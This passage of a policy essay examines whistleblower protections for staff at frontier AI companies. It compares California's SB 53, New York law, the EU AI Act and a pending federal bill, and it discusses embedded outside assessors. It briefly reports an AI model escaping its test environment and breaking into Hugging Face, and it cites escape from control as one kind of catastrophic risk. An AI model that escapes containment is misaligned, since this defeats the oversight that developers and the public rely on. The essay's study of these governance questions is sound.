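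Anonymous complaints are also less persuasive. A board can question a named executive, check what they could have known, and consider what they risk by speaking. It can do little of this with an unsigned note, which might come from a rival. An operator could verify the author's position and tell the board only that the complaint came from a senior executive, but if there are only five of them, even this reveals a lot about who wrote it.

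For these five, the most promising arrangement is probably an escrow run by someone independent of management. It would hold signed complaints detailed enough to investigate, and nobody would see them until two matched. If only one of the five has noticed the deception, there will be no match. That person can still complain alone but will need protection against retaliation.

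## What do laws and company rules now protect?

The laws written for AI companies offer little protection to an executive who complains alone about a chief executive. They cover only reports of illegal conduct or serious danger, and only when those reports are made to certain people.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the law protects some of these companies' employees more than others.

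Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which predates SB 53, allows employees in every industry to report violations of the law. SB 53 placed new duties on AI developers, which gave their staff more violations to report. Developers must now tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks. An employee who reasonably believes that one of these larger developers has misled the public about a catastrophic risk can report this to the authorities.

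Only "covered employees" may report a danger that breaks no law. The Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, limits this group to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could cover anyone who works on information security, or only some members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition as narrow and unprecedented.

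The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must be doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A model that might kill 40 people in each of ten separate incidents would not qualify. Lost share value does not count as damage to property, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2* (2026), so a leader who wipes out billions of dollars of employees' equity has not created a catastrophic risk.

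Under SB 53, covered employees may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. The list does not include journalists or private safety groups, and LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law therefore might not protect an OpenAI employee who helped the twenty House Democrats get answers to the questions they sent Altman in October 2026.

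Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Under the section of law reproduced by FindLaw, they must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. If the evidence made it 60 percent likely that the company would have acted the same way anyway, the company would win under the ordinary civil standard but would probably lose under this one.

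A court can also order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. Employees who win may recover their legal fees. The state's own penalties for retaliation are weak, at up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

### New York and the European Union

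New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It resembles SB 53 in many ways, but the law firm Davis Polk lists the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower protections as one of the main differences. Earlier drafts included them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

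AI staff in New York can still use the state's general whistleblowing law, which covers employees and contractors. It protects them when they tell a supervisor or public body about a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. Workers who face retaliation can sue to recover their jobs and lost pay. An engineer in New York may be safer warning about a danger than one in California, even though only California has a whistleblower law written for AI.

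Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections and rules on internal risk reporting, according to Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act has extended the directive on reporting breaches to violations of the Act. The directive protects many more kinds of people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of protection for relatives a real weakness, because both partners in a San Francisco Bay Area couple often work in AI.

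People in the European Union can report inside the company or to a public authority. They may go to the press if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. If an employer harms someone who has reported, it must prove that it had other good reasons for its action. National laws set the details of compensation.

The directive protects only reports about breaches of the law, but that covers a lot, because the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking the Act. Google DeepMind's London staff have to rely on British law instead.

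### The bills in Congress

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing and rarely extend to AI safety.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. It would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with the power to investigate.

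Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if there was no final decision within 180 days. Those who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. An engineer on $300,000 who was out of work for a year would receive $600,000 in pay. One who immediately found an equally good job would probably receive little for lost pay, even if the dismissal had frightened everyone else in the office. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

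The U.S. Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

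The Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June, would also have protected whistleblowers. But it would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one sponsor's office expected federal rules to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills.

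By early December there were three serious proposals to regulate the most powerful AI systems: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of them would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive.

### Three reports under the rules

Suppose three people at an AI company raise concerns. A safety engineer tells a government authority that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An executive tells the directors that the chief executive misled them about a safety review. A researcher posts online that the chief executive has poor judgement.

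| Report | California | New York's general law | EU directive | Grassley's bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model could help make a weapon | Protected if the engineer is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected if the report concerns a breach of the AI Act | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Chief executive misled the board | Only if it reveals a violation of law or a catastrophic risk | Only if it reveals a violation of law or a public danger | Only if it reveals a breach of EU law | Only if it reveals a violation of federal law, a security lapse or a neglected danger |
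| Chief executive has poor judgement | No | No | No | No |

The engineer's protection in California depends on their job. Companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous abilities, but a contractor who found the same problem would generally have no protection under SB 53.

Legal protection also depends on how much harm the engineer expects. Sayidali and colleagues consider an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's model might escape its test environment, as it did before breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under SB 53, that employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the escape could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Grassley's bill would require only a substantial and specific danger. But because the bill refers to a company's failure to respond, an employee who went to a regulator before telling anyone at the company might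 have a weaker case.

The executive's report resembles an allegation in Ilya Sutskever's memo that Altman had misled Mira Murati about what another executive thought of a safety review. Altman has denied trying to deceive the board. Misleading a colleague or a director does not by itself violate SB 53, but the company might violate it by repeating the false claim in its published account of how it manages catastrophic risk. If the company misled investors, the executive could go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). None of these laws would protect an executive who complained only that the chief executive set colleagues against each other.

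Directors are not employees, so SB 53 does not protect them if colleagues push them off the board for objecting to a chief executive. The EU directive could protect them, but only if they had reported a breach of the law.

The researcher has the least protection, although other laws might help in some cases. American labour law protects many employees who act together over their working conditions, but not supervisors. California also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI engineer who criticised Greg Brockman's political spending while donating to a rival group, may therefore have had more legal protection than a colleague who criticised Brockman's judgement about AI.

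People who begin by reporting privately may later want to go public. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied made their first report to someone outside the organisation, but more than 80 percent made their last report to an outsider. If an engineer warns California's Attorney General of a danger that breaks no law, the warning may go no further, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, according to LawAI. The engineer would probably turn next to a journalist, but SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosures to journalists, even if the danger is imminent.

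### Why a reward needs a fine

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information, if those penalties exceed $1 million. Beri and Baker suggest that a government office for AI whistleblowers pay similar percentages.

Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of fines would work poorly under California's present rules. SB 53 offers no rewards, but if it used the SEC's percentages, the maximum fine of $1 million would produce a reward of at most $300,000. That is far less than the roughly $2 million Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A $10,000 fine for retaliation would produce at most $3,000, and a warning about a danger that breaks no law would produce nothing, because there would be no fine.

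Rewards based on fines also favour people who expose harm after it has happened. If an engineer's warning prevents a disaster, there may be no fine from which to pay a reward. A government could pay for such warnings from a fixed budget instead, but somebody would have to decide how much it was worth to avoid a disaster that might never have happened.

Grassley's bill contains no rewards either. AI staff may still qualify for rewards under older schemes if their company has defrauded investors or the government. Legal 500 gives the example of two investment advisers who settled SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. An employee who thinks a chief executive is reckless, but has no evidence of fraud, cannot claim a reward under these schemes.

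Some employees need help other than money. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country long before a court orders the company to rehire them. Beri and Baker propose giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States offers to some informants.

### The case against broader protection

AI companies have good reasons to resist broader protection. The design of a new model may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a company cannot take back a secret once it is published. American law already has a compromise in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act does not cover disclosures to journalists or disclosures about dangers that are legal.

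In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal worries that companies are too secretive about their algorithms. Companies often treat algorithms as property, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether the algorithms discriminate. Katyal therefore sees whistleblower protection as one way to help insiders hold companies to account.

Security is a stronger argument for confidentiality. A public warning that explained exactly how a model could help someone make a weapon might cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Sending such warnings only to officials avoids this risk, but the officials must be able to act on them. According to LawAI, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. A warning from an employee who is protected from retaliation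 could therefore still have no effect.

Broad protection could also attract people who complain in bad faith. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might report a danger first, so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. SB 53 and Grassley's bill both protect only employees who reasonably believe what they report, so an invented report should fail, though the company may have to pay for a lawsuit first. Courts would find it much harder to decide whether an employee had reasonable grounds to think a chief executive lacked judgement. If the law protected every such opinion, companies would struggle to remove an executive who really was undermining colleagues.

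Companies must also be able to dismiss people for real breaches. SB 53 allows this, but the company needs strong evidence if a protected report may have contributed to the dismissal. For example, protection for Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI fired, would depend largely on whether they had made such a report. As safety researchers, they might well be covered employees, but arguing that people should be able to read a model's reasoning may not count as reporting a specific and substantial danger. Korbak's conversations with METR would not qualify because SB 53 does not list private nonprofits among those to whom staff may report.

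If the three could show that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to give a court detailed reasons for dismissing them, which it has not given publicly. A judge could then compare how OpenAI treated them with how it treated their colleagues.

### Reporting channels and directors' access to staff

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks and violations of the law's AI rules. The company must give the employee monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The company can therefore tell the board about a complaint against the chief executive without telling the chief executive.

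The law requires only that this channel be "reasonable", and does not specify who should run it. LawAI points out that staff may distrust a channel run by the company's own lawyers, or by an executive they might want to report. Companies may also try to identify who wrote an anonymous report, which is easier if only a small safety team can use the channel. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for their belief. An employee with an honest but weakly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and punished, and have no claim under SB 53.

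Outsiders can judge these arrangements only if companies publish them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI, among the companies it assessed, had published its whistleblowing policy. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 companies' safety frameworks rather than their whistleblowing policies. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most scored zero for having an executive dedicated to managing risk.

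Ratings like these measure what companies have promised in writing. Staff may be afraid to use an excellent published policy, and staff at a company with no written policy may still speak freely. OpenAI's good mark for publishing its policy did not show whether the dismissals of October 2026 were fair.

Directors can also talk to staff themselves. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a legal right to inspect company records for purposes related to their role. But records only show what people were willing to write down. A board could give its independent directors the right to interview any employee without the chief executive present. SB 53 does not require this, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an employee who confided in just one director, since a board usually exercises its authority over staff as a group.

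### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November by admitting METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test or study AI models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its agreements with them. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

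The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot refuse them. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An assessor that hopes to keep its access has a reason to avoid annoying the company, much as first-term directors in China seemed to avoid annoying the people who could reappoint them.

These assessors' job is to examine AI systems and how companies manage their risks. They may well hear complaints about executives, since people sometimes tell an outside reviewer what they would not tell their boss. But they have no power over a chief executive, and a company could try to have a description of a named executive's conduct removed from a report as confidential. An employee who confides in them also lacks SB 53's protection, for the same reason that Korbak would. After Korbak's dismissal, OpenAI's staff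 may also be wary of talking freely to METR's assessors.

Outside evaluators need protection too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, recommended legal "safe harbors" for them alongside whistleblower protections. SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation. In September 2026, California enacted a separate law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

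Outside scrutiny of AI companies may soon depend less on their goodwill. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes Dario Amodei's proposal for legislation that includes independent evaluators with "employee-like access".

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators would probably count as a federal authority under SB 53, so a covered employee who reported a catastrophic risk to them would have legal protection, but an employee who told them only that the chief executive could not be trusted would not.
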